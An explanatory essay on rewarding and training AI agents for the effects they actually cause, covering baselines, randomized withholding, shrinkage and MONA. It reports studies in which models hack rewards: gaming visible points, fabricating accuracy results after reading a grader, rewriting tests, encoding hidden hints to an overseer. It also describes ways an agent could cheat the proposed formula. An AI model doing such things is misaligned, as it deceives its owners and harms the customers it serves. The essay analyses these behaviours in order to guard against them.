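People use trials to decide whether an AI system is worth having, but developers can also use outcomes to train an agent directly. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards. If the reward is a measured result in the world, each result might have occurred without the agent's action, just as rain might have fallen without cloud seeding.

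### The case for learning from consequences

Language models learn partly from human ratings, in which an expert judges an answer before anybody has acted on it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that such ratings limit an agent's ability, because it can't discover strategies that the raters don't appreciate. They propose rewards based on measured consequences instead. A language tutor could learn from exam results, a health assistant from the user's heart rate and sleep, and a scientific agent working on global warming from carbon dioxide levels.

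Silver and Sutton's argument is strongest where human judgement is poor. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had cut their working time by 20% when it had added 19%, so a reward based on their opinions would have reinforced the wrong behaviour. Silver and Sutton would still use people's reports of outcomes. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

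They also recognise that a single measure may poorly reflect what the user wants. They suggest a reward function that combines several measures to suit the user's goal and adjusts when the user is dissatisfied, though they admit this can't guarantee perfect alignment.

Silver and Sutton say much less about how to tell which part of a result the agent caused. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker. The checker always returns the same result for a given proof, and there is no proof to check unless the program produces one. But an AI tutor rewarded for exam results could get credit for a student who would have passed without its help. Atmospheric carbon dioxide would be an even worse reward for a single agent, because everyone else's emissions would far outweigh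 its contribution.

### How the learning rule works

A common way to train an agent is the policy gradient, which Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) describe in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*. The agent's policy, π(a|s), is the probability that it takes action *a* in situation *s*. Training changes the agent's parameters in the direction

E[(R − b(s)) ∇ log π(a|s)]

where E means the average over many attempts. R is the reward, and b(s) is a baseline, usually the reward the agent expects in that situation. The last term, ∇ log π(a|s), is the change in the parameters that makes the chosen action more likely. An action that does better than expected therefore becomes more likely, and one that does worse becomes less likely.

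Suppose seeding adds 1 mm of rain in the invented climate of 20 mm and 5 mm days, and an agent seeds on half of the days at random. Its only parameter is the log-odds of seeding, so ∇ log π is +0.5 when it seeds and −0.5 when it doesn't.

| Day | Rain (mm) | Update without a baseline | Baseline (mm) | Update with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, seeded | 21 | +10.5 | 20.5 | +0.25 |
| Wet, unseeded | 20 | −10 | 20.5 | +0.25 |
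| Dry, seeded | 6 | +3 | 5.5 | +0.25 |
| Dry, unseeded | 5 | −2.5 | 5.5 | +0.25 |

Both columns of updates average +0.25, so the agent correctly learns to seed more. Without the baseline, however, each update mostly reflects the weather. The baseline adjusts for the weather, as the rain forecast did in Israel 4.

The baseline causes no bias because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1. Making one action more likely makes the others less likely, so ∇ log π averages to zero in any situation. Multiplying it by a number that doesn't depend on the action still gives an average of zero. For the same reason, any noise that is independent of the agent's choice causes no bias.

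With two actions, the average update is p(1 − p) times the effect of seeding, where *p* is the probability that the agent seeds. The agent's random exploration is therefore a randomized trial. The average update still reflects the effect of seeding if the agent seeds 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones, because the comparison is between seeding and not seeding in the same situation. An agent that always seeds learns nothing, because p(1 − p) is then zero.

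### Unbiased but often wrong

A reward rule that is right on average can still mislead an individual agent. If seeding really increases rain by 5%, about 24% of agents that each ran a seven-winter trial with Israel 4's standard error of 0.07 would get an estimate that seeding reduces rain. Lowering that risk to 5% would take about 1,150 experimental units, or 40 years at Israel 4's pace.

Noise also makes learning harder in simulations, where agents can gather experience easily. Li and colleagues tested agents that took 100 actions in a row, but only the first action affected the final reward. The noise in each reward was ten times as large as the first action's effect. A basic policy gradient method learned the right first action in about 58% of runs, while a popular refinement called PPO learned it in only about 5%.

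### Separating skill from luck

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which of an agent's actions deserve credit for a result. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which the agent's first action chooses between two branches. The agent's last action determines whether it wins on one branch, while a coin toss decides on the other. When the agent wins by coin toss, its last action should get no credit, but several established methods give it some.

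Their own method replays the game with some of the agent's actions swapped for new choices from the same policy, and compares the total rewards. It then divides the credit among the actions using the Shapley value, which Shah used to divide blame for failed runs.

The replay reuses the original random events where it can, which can remove a lot of noise. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a coin toss adds either 100 or nothing to the reward, while the agent's action adds 1 or nothing. An ordinary randomized comparison would need about 62,000 rounds for an 80% chance of detecting the action's effect. If the replay reuses the original coin toss, the difference in reward is exactly 1, and one replay is enough.

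In the test with 100 actions, this method succeeded in every run. But in a version of the skill-and-luck game without added noise, several older methods did as well or slightly better. The replays also take computing time.

Like Shah's tool, the method needs a simulator that developers can rerun. It also assumes that random events at different steps are independent. A storm that lasts several steps violates this assumption unless the simulator's description of each situation includes the storm. Otherwise, once a replay departs from the original run, an unrelated dry spell could replace the storm, and the agent would get credit for the difference.

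Developers also have to choose a baseline to compare the agent with. Li and colleagues tested different baselines for an agent that fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. Nearly every step got a similar amount of credit when the baseline was random actions, but the steps after the door got almost none when the baseline was a policy that could already walk to the goal.

### Picking the luckiest agent

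Suppose a developer tests 20 seeding agents and keeps the one with the best result. If none has any effect and each estimate has a standard error of 0.07, the winner will appear to increase rain by about 14% on average. In a new test, its expected gain would be zero.

Choosing the winner can help if some agents are really better. Suppose their true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2%. The agent with the best result out of 20 would then appear to add about 15% but would really add about 1%. The developer has probably picked an agent slightly better than average, but most of the 15% gain that a customer paid for would be due to luck.

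Picking the top performer also favours erratic agents. If ten of the 20 useless agents have results twice as noisy as the others, the winner will come from the noisier ten about 89% of the time. A developer who repeatedly copies the winner could end up with an agent that takes big gambles, even if those gambles don't improve results on average.

### Learning from someone else's records

An agent can also learn from records of past decisions, which is cheaper and safer than letting it experiment. The danger is that whoever made those decisions may have used information missing from the records.

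The operator who seeded 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones averaged 17 mm of rain on seeded days and 8 mm on unseeded days, although seeding did nothing. If the log lists only whether the operator seeded and how much rain fell, a developer might treat the choices as coin tosses, because the operator seeded on half of the days. The average update would then be 0.25 times the 9 mm difference, or 2.25. That is nine times the update from a real gain of 1 mm, and it would train the agent to seed as often as possible.

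The reasoning that made noise harmless no longer applies, because the weather is a confounder that the log leaves out.

The bias can also make an action look worse than it is, as it does with drugs that doctors give to the sickest patients. If a clerk phones only the customers who seem close to bankruptcy, an agent trained on the payment records may learn that phone calls stop people from paying. Even an agent's own old records can mislead it if they omit something it saw at the time, such as a customer's email promising to pay on Friday.

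### Comparing agents in different conditions

Some training methods, such as GRPO, compare several attempts at the same task. GRPO reinforces the attempts that beat the group's average. The comparison is fair in a simulator, where every attempt can start from the same situation, but agents in the real world rarely get identical conditions.

Suppose one seeding agent works in a region where 60% of days are wet, and another works where 40% are. With the rainfall figures from the invented climate, the first region averages 14 mm a day and the second 11 mm, even if neither agent has any effect. A developer who copies the agent whose region gets more rain is rewarding it for its location.

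The problem gets worse if the agent can choose its own conditions. A drone rewarded for the rain that falls beneath it can increase its reward by flying to a wetter valley. A drone that learns to do this has correctly learned what causes a high reward, but the reward no longer measures what the drone's owner wants.

### Raising the reading instead of the rain

An invoice agent could improve its record by marking difficult customers as "disputed" so they no longer count. A seeding agent could point a sprinkler at the rain gauge. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting the measure of success instead of doing the intended task.

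Noise makes such tricks relatively attractive. Detecting a real 5% increase in rain takes about 2,600 units by the formula for Israel 4, while detecting a trick that raises the gauge readings by 50% takes about 38. An agent that explores both could discover the trick decades before it learned whether seeding works.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested what happens when training rewards a flawed measure. In one of their simple games, an agent is meant to complete laps of a track but earns points for stepping onto arrows along the way. They trained language models on these visible points and kept a hidden score for real progress. The larger models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. Their visible score rose to about 22, while their hidden score ended near zero, compared with about 50 for completing laps. Before training, the models had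 scored badly on both measures.

This was partly a failure to explore. The models found an easy source of points and never tried completing laps, which would also have earned more visible points. In two other games, Çağatan and Zhao used a training method that assigns credit to individual steps more precisely, but it didn't help. Better credit assignment can't correct a reward for the wrong thing or reinforce an action that the agent never tries.

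Another game tests measurement tampering more directly. The agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can use a bucket to make every plant look watered. Without any training on the game, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 points on the visible score and 3.4 on the true one. But Çağatan and Zhao hadn't told the models the goal, so this doesn't show that GPT-5-mini knowingly cheated. In the track game, telling another model to complete laps improved its true score considerably.

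More realistic tasks produce similar behaviour, but less often. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models office and programming tasks that offered shortcuts. In one run of a task to build and evaluate a prediction model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, found that it never opened the finished model, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty file. The rate at which models exploited shortcuts ranged from 0% to 13.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained mainly by reinforcement learning, had the highest rate, while DeepSeek-V3, which shares its underlying model, had a rate of 0.6%. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

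The opportunity to cheat matters as well. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers deliberately let a model edit the tests that graded its code, and during training it learned to replace them with commands that always passed. The researchers don't claim that real coding systems normally give models such access. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) reports little cheating when a second model chose among several possible actions at each step. An AI judge flagged only 17 of 2,300 successful attempts as reward hacking, and offering more actions did not increase the number.

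### Paying Charles Hatfield

Long before AI, people learned from noisy outcomes and signed contracts based on them. Charles Hatfield, whose work for San Diego preceded the flood of 1916, was a sewing machine salesman who studied rainfall tables in public libraries. According to Patterson (1970), he first tried rainmaking in 1902 from a windmill tower on his family's ranch, and later took credit for that year's spring and summer rain along the nearby coast. By 1912 a newspaper in Hemet, California, was reporting that he had completed 15 contracts without a failure.

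Under the Hemet contract, farmers promised a rainmaker $1,000 for each inch of rain in March and April 1912, up to four inches. It was already raining when he arrived. April alone averaged 2.5 inches there, so in a typical year he could have earned $2,500 for that month without affecting the weather.

San Diego set a harder target. Hatfield offered to fill the Morena Reservoir, which was about a third full, within roughly a year for $10,000. If he failed, the city would pay nothing. In December 1915, the council voted four to one to accept. One councilman called the offer “heads the city wins, tails Hatfield loses”, but if natural rain filled the reservoir, the city would owe $10,000 for water it would have received anyway.

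The January storms filled the reservoir until it overflowed. When Hatfield asked for his money, the city attorney, Terence Cosgrove, asked how much of the water he had added himself. Hatfield claimed four billion gallons and called the rest an indirect result of his work. Cosgrove replied that Hatfield had promised ten billion, so the city owed him nothing.

Cosgrove asked the right question far too late. Hatfield had offered to fill the reservoir rather than add a specific amount of water, and nobody could measure his contribution. Cosgrove and his assistant later offered to recommend full payment if Hatfield accepted responsibility for the flood, which killed 22 people according to the City of San Diego's *Flood in San Diego*. Hatfield refused. Courts in two damage cases ruled that the rain was an act of God, and Hatfield's own lawsuit was dismissed in 1938.

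Patterson writes that most people who talked with Hatfield at length thought he believed his own claims. Such a belief is plausible for someone who learned from jobs where he always tried to make rain and rain often followed.

### Executives and the price of oil

Rain is hard to predict, but anyone can look up the price of oil, so an oil company could easily avoid rewarding its executives for a rise in the world price. Bertrand and Mullainathan found in 2001 that oil companies rewarded them anyway. Chief executives' pay responded as much to changes in company value caused by oil prices as to changes in company value in general.

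Davis and Hausman (2018), in *Are Energy Executives Rewarded For Luck?*, found a similar pattern in 24 years of data from 78 American oil and gas companies. A 10% increase in the oil price was associated with a 2% increase in executive pay, or about $160,000 for a chief executive earning the recent average of $8 million. Pay rose more when oil prices rose than it fell when they dropped, and pay was more closely tied to oil prices at companies with more insiders on the board.

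This doesn't prove that the executives were taking advantage of shareholders. High oil prices may create more work for them or lead rival companies to try to hire them away. Davis and Hausman couldn't clearly separate these explanations, although extra work alone doesn't easily explain why the link was stronger at companies with more insiders.

Economists' standard argument for removing luck from pay resembles the analysis of the policy gradient. If executives can't influence the oil price, including it in their pay makes their income riskier without changing which decisions are best for them on average.

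The uneven response to good and bad luck can do more harm. Suppose an executive's pay rises by 3% when the oil price rises 10% and falls by 1% when it falls 10%. If both are equally likely, the executive gains 1% on average. Doubling the company's exposure to oil would double that gain, even if it didn't raise the company's average profit. An AI agent that is rewarded more for good months than it is penalised for bad ones would have the same reason to take risks.

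## How can a reward be tied to the effect an agent caused?

San Diego did not ask how much water Charles Hatfield had added until the reservoir was full. Anyone who wants to pay or train an AI agent based on its effect has to plan how to measure that effect before the agent acts. The most reliable plan is to withhold some of the agent's actions at random.

### A reward based on withheld actions

For the invoice agent, the procedure could have five steps:

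1. The agent declares a case and the action it proposes, such as a reminder for one invoice. It can't take the case back or submit it again. This costs little time, but somebody has to build a gate that the agent can't bypass.
2. A separate system makes a random draw. It carries out the action with a known probability *p* and otherwise withholds it. The cost is whatever good the withheld actions would have done.
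3. After a fixed period, an independent party measures the outcome *Y* for every declared case, including those where the software crashed. The owner has to pay for this and wait for the result.
4. The owner subtracts a forecast *b(X)*, which uses only information *X* from before the draw. Making a good forecast takes past records.
5. The owner scores each case and rewards the agent for the average score. The cost is that the agent has to wait for many cases before the reward means much.

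The score for one case is

(A/p − (1 − A)/(1 − p)) × (Y − b(X))

where *A* is 1 if the system carried out the action and 0 if it withheld it.

Suppose again that 60% of customers pay on time without a reminder and 63% with one. *Y* is 1 for a payment on time and 0 otherwise, the forecast is 0.6 for everyone, and *p* is 0.5. Each case then gets one of four scores:

| | Paid on time | Not paid on time |
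|---|---|---|
| Reminder sent | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| Reminder withheld | −0.8 | +1.2 |

Cases with a reminder average 0.63 × 0.8 − 0.37 × 1.2 = 0.06, and cases without one average zero. The overall average is 0.03, which matches the true effect of 3 percentage points.

An agent gains nothing on average by picking customers who always pay, because each of them scores +0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability. Similarly, a seeding drone would gain nothing on average by flying to a wetter valley.

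The forecast doesn't have to be accurate. If it is 0.5 instead of 0.6, the two groups average 0.26 and −0.20, and the overall average is still 0.03. Sawarni and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this formula, with separate forecasts for cases with and without the intervention. They show that a poor forecast adds noise but no bias, as long as the probability of assignment is known.

A single score is roughly 30 times as large as the effect, so it gives almost no information about the effect. The owner should therefore reward the average score.

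### Ways to cheat the formula

The formula credits the agent with every effect its action has on the measured outcome. If the agent's reminders also made the billing software mark unpaid invoices as paid, the agent would get full credit for those invoices. Random withholding can't prevent this, which is another reason to read the payments from bank records.

The agent could also raise its score by making things worse for customers whose reminders were withheld. For example, if it also handles their phone calls, it could answer them more slowly. The owner can make this harder by hiding the draw from the agent.

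A subtler trick is to create the problem that the action solves. An agent that also writes the invoices could leave out the bank details and then propose a reminder that includes them. The reminder would have a large, real effect. To catch this, the owner could keep a random group of customers away from the agent entirely and check whether the agent's customers pay better overall than that group.

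### The price of withholding less often

If the outcome is equally variable with and without the action, the number of cases needed is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of actions withheld. Withholding one action in ten therefore takes about 2.8 times as many cases as withholding half. The table applies this formula to the gain of 3 percentage points, which takes about 6,500 invoices to detect when half the actions are withheld.

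| Share of reminders sent (*p*) | Invoices needed | Reminders withheld | Months at 10,000 invoices a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6,500 | 3,250 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 10,200 | 2,030 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 18,100 | 1,810 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 164,000 | 1,640 | 16 |

Sending 90% of the reminders takes longer than sending half, but withholds fewer in total. Going from 90% to 99% isn't worthwhile, because it takes nine times as long and withholds reminders from only about 170 fewer customers.

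An owner who keeps training the agent while withholding some reminders loses some on-time payments every month. If there are 10,000 invoices a month and reminders raise the on-time payment rate by 3 percentage points, withholding half the reminders means about 150 fewer on-time payments a month, and withholding a tenth means about 30 fewer.

### Randomizing within an agent's run

Sawarni and colleagues randomized whether a reviewer checked each of an agent's actions. In their simulated shop, each customer-service agent went through 228 tasks ten times. Each request to use a tool, for example to cancel an order, had an equal chance of running directly or going first to the reviewer, a stronger model. The reviewer could approve the request, replace it or suggest a question for the customer.

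Review helped an agent based on GPT-5 nano with order cancellations and item changes, but its effect on payment changes was unclear. For an agent based on Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing read-only requests had almost no effect on average, although it did help when those requests were for account details.

In a simulated phone, reviewing GPT-5 nano's time and calculation tools raised its score by 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Reviewing only the tool that builds timestamps raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). This finding needs to be confirmed in a new trial, because the experiment covered 49 groups of tools and the intervals don't correct for that many comparisons.

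The design can also measure harm. In a coding experiment, the agent received a note after some failed attempts that encouraged it to break the rules by editing the tests. The note raised the rate of violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and by 9.4 points when only one attempt remained, though the intervals for the two estimates overlap.

Sawarni and colleagues also used the randomized shop runs to predict how nine review policies would perform, then tried each policy directly in 456 new runs. Eight of the nine results fell within the predicted 95% intervals. This is encouraging for owners who can't test every policy separately, though the predictions needed extra assumptions about how the effects vary.

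*Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) compared ways of helping agents across nine benchmarks and four models, and found that the same added skill could raise scores by 66 points or by 2. An owner who changes the model should therefore measure the effect again before paying for it.

### Why only part of a measured gain deserves credit

Shrinkage allows for the luck in a measured gain by crediting only part of it. If the true effects of similar agents follow a bell curve around zero, the share to credit is

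spread² / (spread² + error²)

where the spread is the standard deviation of the true effects and the error is the standard error of the estimate. With a spread of 0.05 and Israel 4's standard error of 0.07, the share is 0.0025/0.0074, or about a third. A measured gain of 15% would earn credit for about 5%.

With four times as many cases, the standard error would halve and the owner could credit the agent with a larger share of the gain, about two thirds. With the original number of cases, an agent whose results are twice as noisy would get credit for only about a ninth. This removes the advantage that noisy agents have when a developer picks the best result.

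The owner can use many agents' results to estimate the spread of their true effects. If the measured effects have a standard deviation of 0.086 and each has a standard error of 0.07, the estimated standard deviation of the true effects is √(0.086² − 0.07²), or about 0.05. With only a few agents, the estimate is little better than a guess.

Shrinkage also under-rewards a truly exceptional agent until enough data accumulate. If every agent's result is equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change their ranking. It matters most when agents have different amounts of data, or when the reward depends on the size of the gain.

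### Which information belongs in a contract?

Economists have a general result about removing luck from pay. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considered an employer who sees a result but not the employee's effort. Holmstrom proved that an extra signal can improve the contract if and only if it is informative about the employee's action, beyond what the result already reveals. In symbols, a signal *y* is worthless when the joint probability of the result *x* and the signal, given the action *a*, can be written as

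g(x, y) × h(x, a)

because *y* then adds nothing to what *x* reveals about *a*.

In one of Holmstrom's examples, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. The machine may also stop because a part he doesn't control fails. For the same running time, the best contract pays him more if that part caused the stop.

A signal can be useful without describing the employee's work. The oil price alone is no evidence of an executive's effort, but a high profit is less impressive if the price doubled. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* points out that chief executives' bonuses often ignore how other companies in the industry performed, which seems to conflict with the principle. The same reasoning supports subtracting a forecast from the invoice agent's results, because a payment from a customer who nearly always pays is weak evidence that the agent had any effect.

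The theorem doesn't apply directly to AI. Holmstrom assumed that the employee dislikes risk, so an employer has to pay extra for exposing them to luck. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring an employee who is indifferent to risk, and an ordinary training algorithm that maximises average reward is closer to that kind of employee. The better reason to remove luck from an AI's reward is that noise slows learning and makes it easy to select the wrong agent.

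A signal may cost more than it is worth, and Holmstrom's result doesn't give its value. Holmstrom notes that employers can save money by investigating only bad results, or a random sample. Random checks are safer when an agent might inflate its results, because inflated results will look good, so checking only bad results would miss them.

### When the seller sets the baseline

Buyers of forest carbon credits pay for an effect that is estimated without a randomized comparison. A project protects a forest and sells credits for the deforestation it prevented. Under the first generation of rules, this amount was estimated by subtracting the actual deforestation from the deforestation predicted without the project. Projects chose the reference areas used for the predictions and could also choose among several approved methods.

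*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, April 2026) gives the most recent estimate of over-crediting. It combined six independent evaluations of 44 projects and found that the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evidence justified (95% interval 5.4 to 26.5). A few large projects dominate that figure, and the average ratio per project was 4.1. Even so, 36 of the 44 projects appeared to reduce deforestation.

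The reference areas were often easier to reach than the forests they represented. For one project in Peru, the average travel time was 14 hours in the reference area and 26 hours in the project area. In the 17 projects that Swinfield and colleagues could compare, reference areas lost forest about 1.7 times as fast as better-matched land, though with so few projects this difference was not statistically significant. The models used to predict future deforestation seem to have overestimated it further.

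The independent evaluations were not randomized either, so they could have missed some differences between the forests. But Swinfield and colleagues cite an analysis that found an unrecorded difference would need several times the influence of the strongest recorded one to overturn the evidence of over-crediting.

A seller of AI agents could inflate its results in the same way. Suppose 63% of reminded customers pay, and the seller forecasts that 50% would have paid without reminders. Subtracting the forecast gives a gain of 13 points, more than four times the true gain of 3. The same bad forecast does not bias the randomized formula, because the cases where reminders were withheld correct for it. The owner should still finalize the forecast before the draw.

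Newer rules for forest credits have independent data providers calculate the baseline, but the providers still predict it in advance from past deforestation. Regions might join when they expect deforestation to fall anyway, or clear extra forest before joining. Swinfield and colleagues therefore recommend issuing credits only after comparing each project with what happened in similar unprotected forests. Buyers have reason to care, since the market has shrunk to about a quarter of its 2022 peak of $2 billion, according to the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*.

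### When withholding is unethical, slow or impossible

A hospital can't let a random draw decide whether doctors hear about a suspected stroke, but it could exclude urgent cases and randomize where it lacks the capacity to help everyone. If an agent finds 200 patients who might benefit from a call and the nurses can make only 100 calls, choosing 100 patients at random withholds no more calls than a waiting list would. The hospital could also randomize between two acceptable treatments. In either case, the reward would not reflect the urgent cases.

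Sometimes an agent's effect can't be measured against doing nothing. An agent that heats a building has to hand control to something else, such as the old thermostat schedule, and the reward then measures the agent's advantage over that schedule.

Late effects are a harder problem. A pushy reminder might bring in a payment this week and lose the customer next year. If reminders raise the share of customers who leave from 1% to 1.1%, detecting the increase would take about 260,000 invoices, 40 times as many as detecting the gain in payments. Losing those customers could easily cost more than the faster payments are worth. The owner can hold back part of the reward until later results arrive, but an agent trained every week will have learned from the early payments long before then.

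When an agent takes a single large action, such as advising a city on where to build a dam, there are no other cases to average over, so any error in the forecast becomes an error in the agent's score. Testing the agent on many smaller decisions is useful only if success at those predicts success with the dam.

### Rewarding approved steps instead

An owner who can't measure an action's effect can ask an overseer to judge the action in advance. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that does this, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action partly for the rewards that follow it. MONA rewards each action only for its immediate result and for how useful the overseer expects it to be later. The agent then has no incentive to set up a trick that brings reward several steps later, even one the overseer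 would never have noticed.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, which its poor programs could pass. When trained with MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of good tests.

The protection works only if approval is not based on outcomes. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided whether to grant the loan. The trained model learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone when Farquhar and colleagues based their approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from each summary.

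MONA also gives up good strategies that no overseer would foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of “Move 37”, which the Go program AlphaGo played and which baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. MONA can't stop one-step tricks, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers instead of computing them. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose misbehaviour they thought developers could still detect and correct.

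In practice, the overseer may be another model, which could be a weak point. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested trained overseers in a small game where an agent can block a camera to score twice. The best run had no observed cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with a perfect overseer. The runs with trained overseers were hundreds of times shorter than the original runs, so the agent may have needed more training.

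When reward depends on an overseer's approval instead of outcomes, the greatest loss is the chance to learn that the overseer is wrong. An overseer who believed in cloud seeding would approve every promising flight, and the agent's reward would be the same whether or not it rained. The owner could run occasional randomized trials and tell the overseer which kinds of action work. This would correct some mistaken beliefs, but approval would then depend partly on outcomes, which would restore some of the incentive to cheat.
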